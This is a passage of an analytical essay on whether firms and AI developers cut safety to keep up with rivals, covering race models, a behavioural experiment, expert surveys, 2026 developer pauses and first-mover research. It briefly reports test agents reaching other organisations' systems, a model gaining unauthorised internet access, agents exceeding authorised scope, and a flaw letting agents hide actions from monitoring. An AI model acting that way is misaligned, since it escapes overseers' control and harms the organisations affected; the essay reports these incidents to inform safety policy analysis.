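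Other evidence is more about what people say than what firms decide. Jensen Huang's claim that every company needed an OpenClaw strategy was an appeal to follow the crowd, and the enthusiast in Charity Majors's essay argued for dropping code review because another company had dropped it. Neither shows how many firms changed their permissions as a result. Simulations can't show this either. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model make decisions for 300 simulated firms, but they built peer influence into the design.

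Failures with AI are often widely reported, which is a serious objection to the argument that firms overlook them. Newspapers around the world covered the attack on Hugging Face, and the Meta researcher's emptied inbox became a standard warning about OpenClaw. Companies' retreats can be public too. Duolingo's memo provoked such a backlash that within weeks von Ahn said he did not see AI as replacing what his employees did. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said the company would recruit people for customer service again, after cost-cutting had lowered quality.

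If failures get more attention than successes, the bias is reversed. Suppose all 90 failures are visible but five of the ten successful firms keep quiet to protect their advantage. The visible average then falls to 0.61, which makes boldness look even worse than it is.

News coverage of failures favors good stories, so reporters are more likely to cover an agent that deletes a stranger's email than one that costs slightly more than the clerk it replaced. Incident databases share this weakness to some extent, and they rarely show how many firms used the same practice without trouble. The public record may therefore overrepresent spectacular accidents relative to ordinary disappointments. A manager who relies on it could fear rogue agents too much and still overestimate how much money the typical agent makes.

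Some failures are also missing because they haven't happened yet. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student's prize essay, simulates an organisation whose employees defer too readily to AI. Average errors fall by 38%, but the worst quarterly losses rise by 56%, and a 54% gain in productivity hides the danger. These figures follow from Hatmi's assumptions and don't measure any real company. He assumes that a crisis occurs in only 8% of quarters. At that rate, most firms would get through their first year without one and could honestly report success.

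A firm that copies a winner may leave out the dangerous part, as the companies behind OpenClaw's more guarded successors did. Liu and Tsay mention that imprecise copying can benefit a community by producing new variations. Suppose a firm adopts a bold winner's agent but caps its spending, so that a success brings the firm to 3 and a failure leaves it with 0.9. Its average is 1.11, slightly better than caution, even though the original bet was worse than caution. Imprecise copying can also hurt a firm, as it would a rival that dropped code review to match Fin but lacked Fin's discipline.

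### How to find out

With dated records of the permissions each firm gives its AI agents, a researcher could compare firms before and after a rival's success became public. If firms loosen permissions because a new AI model came out, they should do so at about the same time, whether or not they know of the rival's success. If they are copying the rival, the firms that follow it closely, perhaps because they share investors or attend the same conference, should loosen theirs first.

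That comparison wouldn't show whether firms adopt unsupervised agents because they don't hear about the failures, but a trade association could test this with its members. It could send a random half the usual success stories about unsupervised agents, and send the other half the results of every firm that began using them in the same year, including those that closed or restored approvals. If members who received the full record grant their agents fewer permissions than the others six months later, the missing failures had been increasing adoption. If both groups grant the same permissions, lower costs or fear of falling behind are likelier explanations.

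Pairs of firms that used the same settings but had different luck would be especially informative. For example, a swindler might find one shop's refund agent and miss another that was just as exposed. If rivals copy the lucky shop and avoid the settings of the unlucky one, they are reacting to the result rather than the risk, as the participants did when they saw the $11.10 and $1.10 records.

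## Does falling behind make developers cut safety?

A firm that copies a lucky rival may misjudge the odds, whereas competitors in a race know the risk and take it because each would rather gamble than lose to someone less careful. Accepting the risk knowingly also distinguishes racing from selection. Most research on racing covers the companies and countries that develop AI, not the firms that use it.

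### How much safety a team gives up

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

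A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. When e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

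s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the result is above 1, they take full precautions.

With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. All five teams make the same cut, so the most capable team still wins, but each team's expected payoff falls from 0.20 to 0.08. In the 100-firm example, by contrast, gambling changed which firm came first.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2, meaning the largest possible capability gap between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

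| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge of capabilities all raise the risk in this table. With n teams and enmity e, a team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses safety s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the top team's lead over the second, Δ. Suppose the leader works at safety s. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, and would then succeed with probability s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The two options are equally good for the second team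 when s = Δ/e, so it will overtake a leader that is any safer than that. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 means a 60% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 lets the leader take full precautions.

In that case the leader cuts safety because another team is close behind, and a team far behind puts no pressure on the leader.

The pattern in the table has exceptions. When capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Making capabilities public can also be safer than keeping them private when both capability and enmity matter little. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.25, the chance of disaster is 42% if capabilities are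 public and 73% if each team knows only its own.

### Luck, losers and disasters worse than defeat

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relax both assumptions for two competitors. If luck also affects who wins, cutting corners on safety improves a competitor's chances less. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Otherwise, public knowledge is often safer, because rivals that discover a wide gap compete less.

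Their other change, which lets the loser's AI also do harm, raises the overall risk, partly because the loser is usually the weaker competitor and takes fewer precautions. Each side also has a reason to rely on the other's precautions. This version seems closer to real AI development, since a company in third place can still release a dangerous system.

A team's willingness to risk a disaster also depends on how bad it considers a disaster compared with losing. With e = 1, it considers the two equally bad, so it has nothing to lose by risking a disaster to avoid defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats this view as a mistake. It models countries rather than firms, and gives them a choice between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It counts an uncontrolled superintelligence as potentially worse than a rival's supremacy, and argues that self-interest could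 lead countries towards a moratorium.

But greater danger can also prolong a race. In the baseline model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops advancing also stops the risk, so a uniformly higher risk shortens the race. In another version, the technology a firm has already built stays dangerous after the firm stops advancing. A severe risk that is no longer growing can't stop the race in this version, because stopping doesn't reduce it. Raising the risk by the same amount at every stage prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect.

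### When regulation helps and when it backfires

If teams copy whoever is doing well, they can end up with unsafe methods that leave all of them worse off. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with pairs of teams that need W steps to win a large prize. Unsafe teams move s times as fast as safe ones and save the cost of precautions, but with probability p they suffer a setback that destroys what they have earned. A third type, conditional teams, starts safe and then copies the opponent's last move.

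When the prize is close, it outweighs anything the teams earn on the way. Call each team's share of the prize per step 1 when both are safe. Two unsafe teams finish sooner and expect (1 − p)s each. An unsafe team that meets a safe one wins the whole prize and expects 2(1 − p)s, while the safe team gets nothing. So two teams are better off safe if:

1 > (1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/s

But a team that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being safe only if:

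1 + 0 > 2(1 − p)s + (1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Between these thresholds, unsafe methods spread even though everyone would be better off without them. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the ranges are:

| Chance of a setback | Better for the teams | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
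| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

With more than two teams, the middle range grows and the top range disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

When the prize is distant, regular earnings matter more and careful strategies take over. If setbacks are also unlikely, teams may be more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk instead. The chance that someone detects unsafe work also becomes more important than speed. A shop that uses refund agents is probably closer to this case, since it earns money every month and has no finish line. Racing therefore explains the behavior of AI developers better than that of most of their customers.

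The claim that enforcing safety can be harmful depends on what counts as harm. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff to the teams, and even when they let setbacks spread, the damage falls only on other racers. Suppose the chance of a setback is 20%. Unsafe teams then earn an average of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, compared with 1 for safe teams. If each setback also causes outsiders a loss of 1, their average loss of 0.2 cancels the gain from the extra speed. Any larger loss to outsiders would make safety the better choice for society, though regulation would still count as harmful in the model.

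### A race between paid volunteers

In these models, competitors calculate well or copy those who succeed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

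Each participant played a company racing one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

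Players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with how often they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, someone who played Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum faced a 30% risk.

These rules make it worthwhile to match a rival. The table gives a player's expected earnings, in units, over a race of nine rounds, the average length, if both players stick to one choice throughout:

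| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 60% and 90%, two players do best if both stay safe, but a player who expects an unsafe rival earns more by being unsafe too. At 10%, a player earns more by being unsafe whatever the rival does, and both do slightly better when both are unsafe than when both are safe.

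Participants played Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90%. The difference between the groups was 0.03 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. Willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict Unsafe choices either, contrary to another prediction.

At the 10% risk level, participants played Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups. A caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages are clear. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. About 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between risk levels were no longer significant once the researchers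 controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

Most clearly, people played Unsafe more often after their rival had. For a player who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of switching by 1.9, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allowed for this, the factor was 1.3, which would turn a 50% chance into about 57%, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

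The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by a factor of about 1.3. This effect was barely significant with players' first-round choices included in the analysis and not significant without them. A simpler analysis gave an estimate in the opposite direction. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead played Unsafe more. A player can only get ahead by playing Unsafe more often than the rival, so leaders tend to be players who were readier to play Unsafe in the first place, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate.

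Fernández Domingos and Han call their findings on rivals and position exploratory and say the results don't establish cause and effect. They also fitted a model in which people copy successful strategies. It reproduces the rough pattern across risk levels, but it fits best when success hardly affects whom people copy, so it adds little support.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken alone. The stakes were about £2, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. When a real developer has a setback, some of the harm can fall on other people, which gives it less reason to be careful, but it also has far more to lose. The experiment is modest evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but it shows little about whether a trailing company cuts safety more than a leading one.

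### What experts think of the race

AI experts take racing seriously as a danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the next five years.

The experts gave "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe AI, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. This tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, but the fifth-placed risk scored only 0.05 lower, so the order of the top five means little. The experts put the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if organisations carried on as usual, and at 7% if they took practical, cost-effective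 precautions. This was one of the largest drops, which may mean that the experts think racing is relatively easy to restrain, though Saeri and colleagues note that higher estimates also had further to fall.

A catastrophe here includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody dies. Competitive dynamics were not among the top five when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. The percentages are the experts' opinions, not measured frequencies. Han, who worked on both the race model and the experiment, is also one of the Delphi study's many authors.

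### The AI developers in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the clearest sign of racing in the year's record, because the company tied its caution to its rivals' progress. The policy closely resembles the model with public capabilities, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

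That summer the public learned that agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. So Anthropic held back after a visible failure, regardless of what its February policy allowed.

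OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it restarted on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access. It had also tested the new security by having teams of agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. Later that month, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

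These pauses fit the view that developers correct themselves after failures. But the pauses were short and partial, and the companies kept releasing products. The news agency AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A company might pause for only a few weeks because it fixed its problem quickly or because it was afraid to stop for longer. Telling these explanations apart would require a harder case, such as a developer that still had no fix after several months while its rivals moved ahead.

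OpenAI's decision to hold back its next model is better evidence of correction. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a nearly finished product costs a company sales and gives competitors time. Fear of regulators or lawsuits may have contributed, but that would still count as correction.

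In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators and that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat, though he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

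This pattern fits racing rather well. Developers who know the danger but fear being overtaken would want everyone to slow down together. On their own, they would promise only measures that barely slow them down. Letting evaluators in is useful, but it doesn't slow a company down unless the evaluators can stop something. An agreed slowdown could also suit a company that is already ahead, because it would help preserve its lead.

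In its filing for a stock-market listing, published on 26 October, Anthropic warns that using AI to speed up its own research may advance its models faster than it can develop safeguards (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, 2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic is reckless. But it is further evidence that the company knows the danger of continuing.

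Spending commitments may make it harder for AI companies to pause training. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spend more than $500 billion on computing over a decade, and must pay for many portions of that computing whether or not it uses them. Spread evenly, the commitment is about $1 billion a week. A company that pauses training can use some of its computers to serve customers, but a long and complete pause would be extremely expensive, even if no rival gained from it.

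### What revenue can show about the cost of an incident

Anthropic grew so quickly in 2026 that its problems may not seem to have hurt it. Daily Sabah reports that its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that $11.56 billion of this came in the second quarter, when the company also made an operating profit of $974 million. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts the net loss at $80.7 billion, but about $72 billion of that came from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, not from spending.

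These accounts end on 30 June, before the public learned of the incidents. No customer could yet have left because of them.

Later figures are less reliable. In August Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That figure is blank in the filing, according to Kahawatungu. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. A mid-August report had said only that it was above $40 billion. If these numbers are roughly right, both companies grew strongly after the incidents.

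Revenue growth after an incident still doesn't measure what the incident cost, because the company might have grown more without it. Suppose a developer's annual revenue rises from $40 billion to $70 billion after an accident, but would otherwise have reached $80 billion. The accident cost it $10 billion a year, although its revenue rose by 75%. When demand for AI is growing this fast, a company's revenue can rise even if it loses many customers. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic wouldn't reveal the loss either, since both had incidents in the same months.

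Customers also take time to leave. A business that has built its software around one company's models may need months to switch, and a contract may prevent it from leaving sooner. Anthropic's number of large customers rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to 30 September, a period that does include the summer. But that number includes every customer that paid at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, so one that had spent that much by June and left in August would still be counted in September.

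A developer can lose money without losing customers. Pausing training for weeks delays future products, and a shelved model earns nothing, but neither reduces this quarter's revenue. Share values might reflect such costs sooner, but they also respond to many other things. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company disclosed financial details and during a wider fall in technology shares. It is not known how much of that cut, if any, was due to the incidents.

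Revenue doesn't include the costs to other people. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and each of them may have had to investigate at its own expense. A much larger accident could cost more than the developer can repay. Anthropic warns in its filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO*.

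## Does moving first win the market, and does the lead last?

A developer that cuts back on safety to finish first gains little if a rival overtakes it a few months later. Since the 1970s, marketing researchers and economists have studied whether the first firm to sell a new kind of product stays ahead. Their work shows how much a head start helps, because they recorded when firms entered a market, but it doesn't show whether recklessness helps, since they didn't record how careful the firms were.

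### How dead pioneers dropped out of the data

By the 1980s, pioneers seemed to have a large advantage. Much of the evidence came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database in which companies described their own business units. In one study of 371 consumer-goods businesses, pioneers held an average of 29% of their market, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%. The magazine Advertising Age found that 19 of 25 brands that had led their markets in 1923 were still in first place in 1983.

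Golder and Tellis (1993) explain in *Pioneer Advantage* why these figures mislead. PIMS covered only surviving businesses. One person in each business decided whether to call it "one of the pioneers", and 52% of the businesses, including direct competitors, got that label. The 1923 brands had already won their markets, but they had not necessarily entered them first. Kodak, for instance, began selling cameras in 1888, almost half a century after the daguerreotype.

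To find pioneers that had failed, Golder and Tellis consulted sources written when each market was new. They used 450 articles and 125 books to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. In 1965, for example, Financial World magazine called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

They could identify the first seller in 36 of the categories. They also looked at the "early leader", the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

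| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers. In markets that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years, and the typical pioneer led for only five years. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers, and Trommer's Red Letter sold light beer 14 years before Miller Lite.

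The earlier studies left out pioneers that failed, which explains much of the gap between their results and these. Surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19%. Counting failed pioneers as zero lowers the average to 10%, compared with about 30% in the earlier studies. Golder and Tellis think the rest of the gap probably comes from firms that wrongly called themselves pioneers. Their choice of markets doesn't explain the gap, because it should have favored pioneers. They picked 19 of the 36 markets for having a famous pioneer or a long-lived leader, and pioneers did even worse in the other 17.

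However, the table doesn't show that waiting is safer. A firm counted as an early leader only if it had already pulled ahead, so the 8% leaves out every later entrant that never did. The same mistake made pioneers look so strong in the older data. A fair comparison would include all pioneers and all later entrants.

Researchers also disagree about who was first. Golder and Tellis say 3M pioneered copying machines, nine years before Xerox. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they consider a separate market. Golder and Tellis reply to this kind of objection that any market leader can be called a pioneer if its market is defined narrowly enough. Failure is also hard to define. The Los Angeles Times (1996) quotes a critic who thought the 47% failure rate was too high because many start-ups go out of business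 by being sold at a profit.

Marvin Lieberman, who has reviewed this research since the 1980s, now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*. But he also thinks nobody has solved the problem that failed firms are missing from the data.

### A large share can come with low profits

Most of these studies measure market share because it is easier to find than profit. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, measured profit and found that moving first is, on average, a disadvantage in the long run. Pioneers won more customers, but their higher costs outweighed this. They earned more than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and less after that. The study's PIMS data also left out pioneers that had failed, so the average for all pioneers may be worse.

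Going first can be worthwhile even if it leads to a long-run disadvantage. Suppose a pioneer earns $10 million a year more than its rivals for 13 years, then $10 million a year less for the next 13. At a discount rate of 10%, the early advantage has a present value of $71 million, and the later disadvantage costs $21 million. An owner would accept that trade, and so would a manager who expects to leave within ten years.

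The benefit of being first is also hard to separate from the strengths of the firms that manage it. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) found that pioneers with weak technological capabilities survived poorly compared with firms that entered a new product generation later or not at all. Washington State provided a cleaner test when it legalised marijuana shops and used a lottery to decide who could open, which made the order of entry random. *Three Essays on Entry Timing*, a dissertation on these shops, reports that pioneers were more likely to have an advantage where rivalry was more intense, so competition doesn't always erode a head start.

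### What makes a lead last

Lieberman and Montgomery list four things that can protect a first mover: technology that others can't copy, scarce resources such as the best locations, customers who would find it expensive or difficult to switch, and network effects. Without at least one of these, they argue, moving first gives no lasting advantage.

Followers also have advantages. They can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and sell to customers whom the pioneer has already taught to want the product. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research by Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and that they copied 60% of such innovations within four years. The average time rivals took to enter a new market also fell, from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986.

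Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, argue that the outcome depends on how quickly the market and the technology change. Zawya's *First mover truths* (2005) describes the four combinations:

| Market growth | Technological change | Prospects of the first mover |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Best chance of a lasting lead |
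| Fast | Slow | Lasting lead if the firm has strong resources |
| Slow | Fast | Years of losses, which only a rich firm can survive |
| Fast | Fast | Highly vulnerable |

When technology changes slowly, latecomers struggle to offer anything better. When it changes fast, they can start with the new technology while the pioneer is still tied to the old one. Fast market growth also hurts the pioneer, which often can't serve all the new customers. Zawya's example of a fast-growing market with slow-changing technology is the Walkman, which still had about 48% of its market ten years after Sony launched it. But the article seems to have mistaken the winner for the pioneer, because Golder and Tellis found that Panasonic had sold personal stereos nine years before Sony.

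Other evidence mostly supports the point about technology. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of European mobile phone companies in which the pioneers of 2G lost their advantage in market share and profit when 3G arrived. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that, across 36 product categories, pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later technology was much better. They also did worse where customers cared most about quality, and better where customers wanted variety.

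Network effects don't always protect pioneers. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 45 office products and consumer durables in which network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average, although they helped large pioneers and those with radical products. Another study found that strong network effects helped pioneers when a product worked with its own earlier versions but not with rival products, and hurt them when the reverse was true.

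### Growing too fast

A firm can win the race for customers and still lose money. Sterman, Henderson and colleagues (2007), in *Getting Big Too Fast*, simulate two firms selling a new product whose cost falls with experience. A firm that cuts its price sells more, so it gains experience, its costs fall and it can cut its price again. In their main case, costs fall by 30% each time the total number of units a firm has made doubles:

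Unit cost = starting cost × (total units made ÷ starting units)^γ, where γ = log₂ 0.7 ≈ −0.51

This feedback loop seems to favor the firm that grows first. In the simulation, an aggressive firm cuts prices and builds enough capacity for at least 80% of the market, while a conservative firm aims for half and accepts less if it fears overcapacity. "Aggressive" describes a firm's pricing and expansion, not its approach to safety.

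The trouble comes from forecasting. Capacity takes a year on average to adjust, so firms have to predict demand, and they assume that recent growth will continue. Suppose orders have risen from 20 million to 30 million in a year. The firms expect 45 million next year, and an aggressive firm builds capacity for 80% of that, or 36 million. But if most people who want the product already own one, orders might fall to 15 million. Even if the firm won 80% of those orders, it would use only a third of its capacity.

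The table gives each firm's total profit over 40 years, in billions of dollars at present value. Sales peak after about 20 years in the slow market and about six in the fast one.

| Capacity and market | Both aggressive | Aggressive against conservative | Conservative against aggressive | Both conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts at once, slow | 3.2 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Adjusts at once, fast | 6.5 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
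| Adjusts with a lag, slow | −7.0 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Adjusts with a lag, fast | −19.7 | −1.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

If capacity could adjust at once, an aggressive strategy would always pay, and it would pay most in the fast market. Because capacity adjusts with a lag, the strategy loses in the fast market whatever the rival does. The aggressive firm still gets the cost advantage it sought, ending with costs 57% below its rival's, but it loses more from idle capacity than it gains from that advantage.

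In the slow market with a lag, Sterman and colleagues' payoffs are those of a game of chicken, although they call it a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better to be aggressive whatever the other does. Here, a firm facing an aggressive rival makes 0.9 if it gives way and loses 7.0 if it fights. Each firm therefore wants to convince the other that it won't back down, and both lose heavily if neither backs down.

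Their real-world example is JDS Uniphase, which made fibre-optic equipment. It expanded quickly in the late 1990s, when orders were growing faster than it could fill them. After demand collapsed, it cut 81% of its workforce, it lost about $60 billion between 2001 and 2003, and its share price fell by 99%.

The result depends on the model's assumptions. An aggressive strategy would do better if the firm could use spare capacity for its next product, or if the number of potential customers kept growing. It would do worse if firms in the model could go bankrupt, or if rivals could learn from the leader's experience. Sterman and colleagues suggest that a firm in a fast market might let its rivals overexpand, then buy them cheaply when they fail.

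### Companies that develop AI models

AI developers are in the worst position to keep a lead, because their market and technology are both changing fast. OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models 19 days apart in September 2026. If customers mostly agree on which model is better, a developer that falls behind can win them back with its next release. Products such as OpenClaw also make switching easier by letting users choose the model, although businesses may still take months to switch.

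Revenue also suggests that being first did not let OpenAI keep Anthropic out of the market, though OpenAI has hardly failed. OpenAI created the mass market for chatbots with ChatGPT in 2022, but by the summer of 2026 press reports, citing unnamed sources, put Anthropic's annualised revenue in the same range as OpenAI's.

AI developers also face the danger shown in Sterman's simulation. If demand levels off sooner than expected, a developer with commitments like Anthropic's $500 billion for computing could have the best AI model and still lose a great deal of money. But computers that served one model can usually serve the next, and customers may keep finding new uses for AI. These are the two conditions that make aggression safer in the simulation. Demand may also be far from its peak.

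A lead would last much longer if each generation of models helped its developer build the next. Something similar happened in memory chips, according to Lieberman and Montgomery, where Samsung was first with several generations in a row because it reinvested the high profits it earned at the start of each one. An AI developer might also use each generation of models to speed up its research. To detect this, it would be useful to measure whether the gap between the best model and the second best is growing, and how long a model that anyone can download takes to match the leader, since counting how often first place changes hands wouldn't be enough. If free models catch up within months, the leader can charge a high price only for those months.

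### Firms that only use agents

A shop that uses an agent has less to protect, since its rivals can buy the same one. In the refund desk example, dropping approvals gained the shop $200,000 in a normal year and, with customers bearing half the cost of a disaster, $65,000 a year on average. If all its rivals drop approvals too, and competition forces every shop to pass the $200,000 on to customers through lower prices, the first shop loses its advantage but still carries the risk. Each shop is then $135,000 a year worse off on average than before any of them dropped approvals. A shop that restored its approvals would be $200,000 a year worse off, because it would have to match the lower prices without the savings, so each shop would lose money by being the first to go back.

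Some early gains survive easy copying. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of money market funds, which are easy to imitate. The first fund of its kind had an average market share of 29.2%, compared with 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third. In a Norwegian city, shoppers kept preferring the first discount grocery chain even though its rivals' shops were much the same. But those customers knew which business had come first, while few people buying shoes will know or care which shop first let an agent pay refunds.

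For most firms that use agents, an early gain will probably last only if it depends on something rivals can't buy, such as years of well-kept customer records or staff who know how to find an agent's mistakes. In a study of 4,480 firms in China, pioneers that were larger or committed more resources did better in market share and profit. Such firms might gain a much larger advantage from the same agent than a small shop could.

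That could make an industry more concentrated, with a few "superstar" firms taking a growing share of its sales. It still wouldn't show that adopting early caused their success, because capable firms are likely to adopt early and to grow anyway. To separate the effect of early adoption from that of capability, a company that sells agents could copy Washington's lottery and choose at random which customers get a new feature first, then compare their profits with those of the other customers several years later.

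Firms may race for a head start even where it is worth very little. *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007) describes experiments in which people kept believing in the benefits of moving first even after the experimenters gave the opposite idea a name, the "rapid responder". People with business experience were also slow to change their minds, and the belief seemed to come from personal experience and the surrounding culture. A manager who holds this belief has a reason to skip a month of safety checks, even though the early leaders in the post-war markets that Golder and Tellis studied entered five years after the first firms.

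## What four past technology races show

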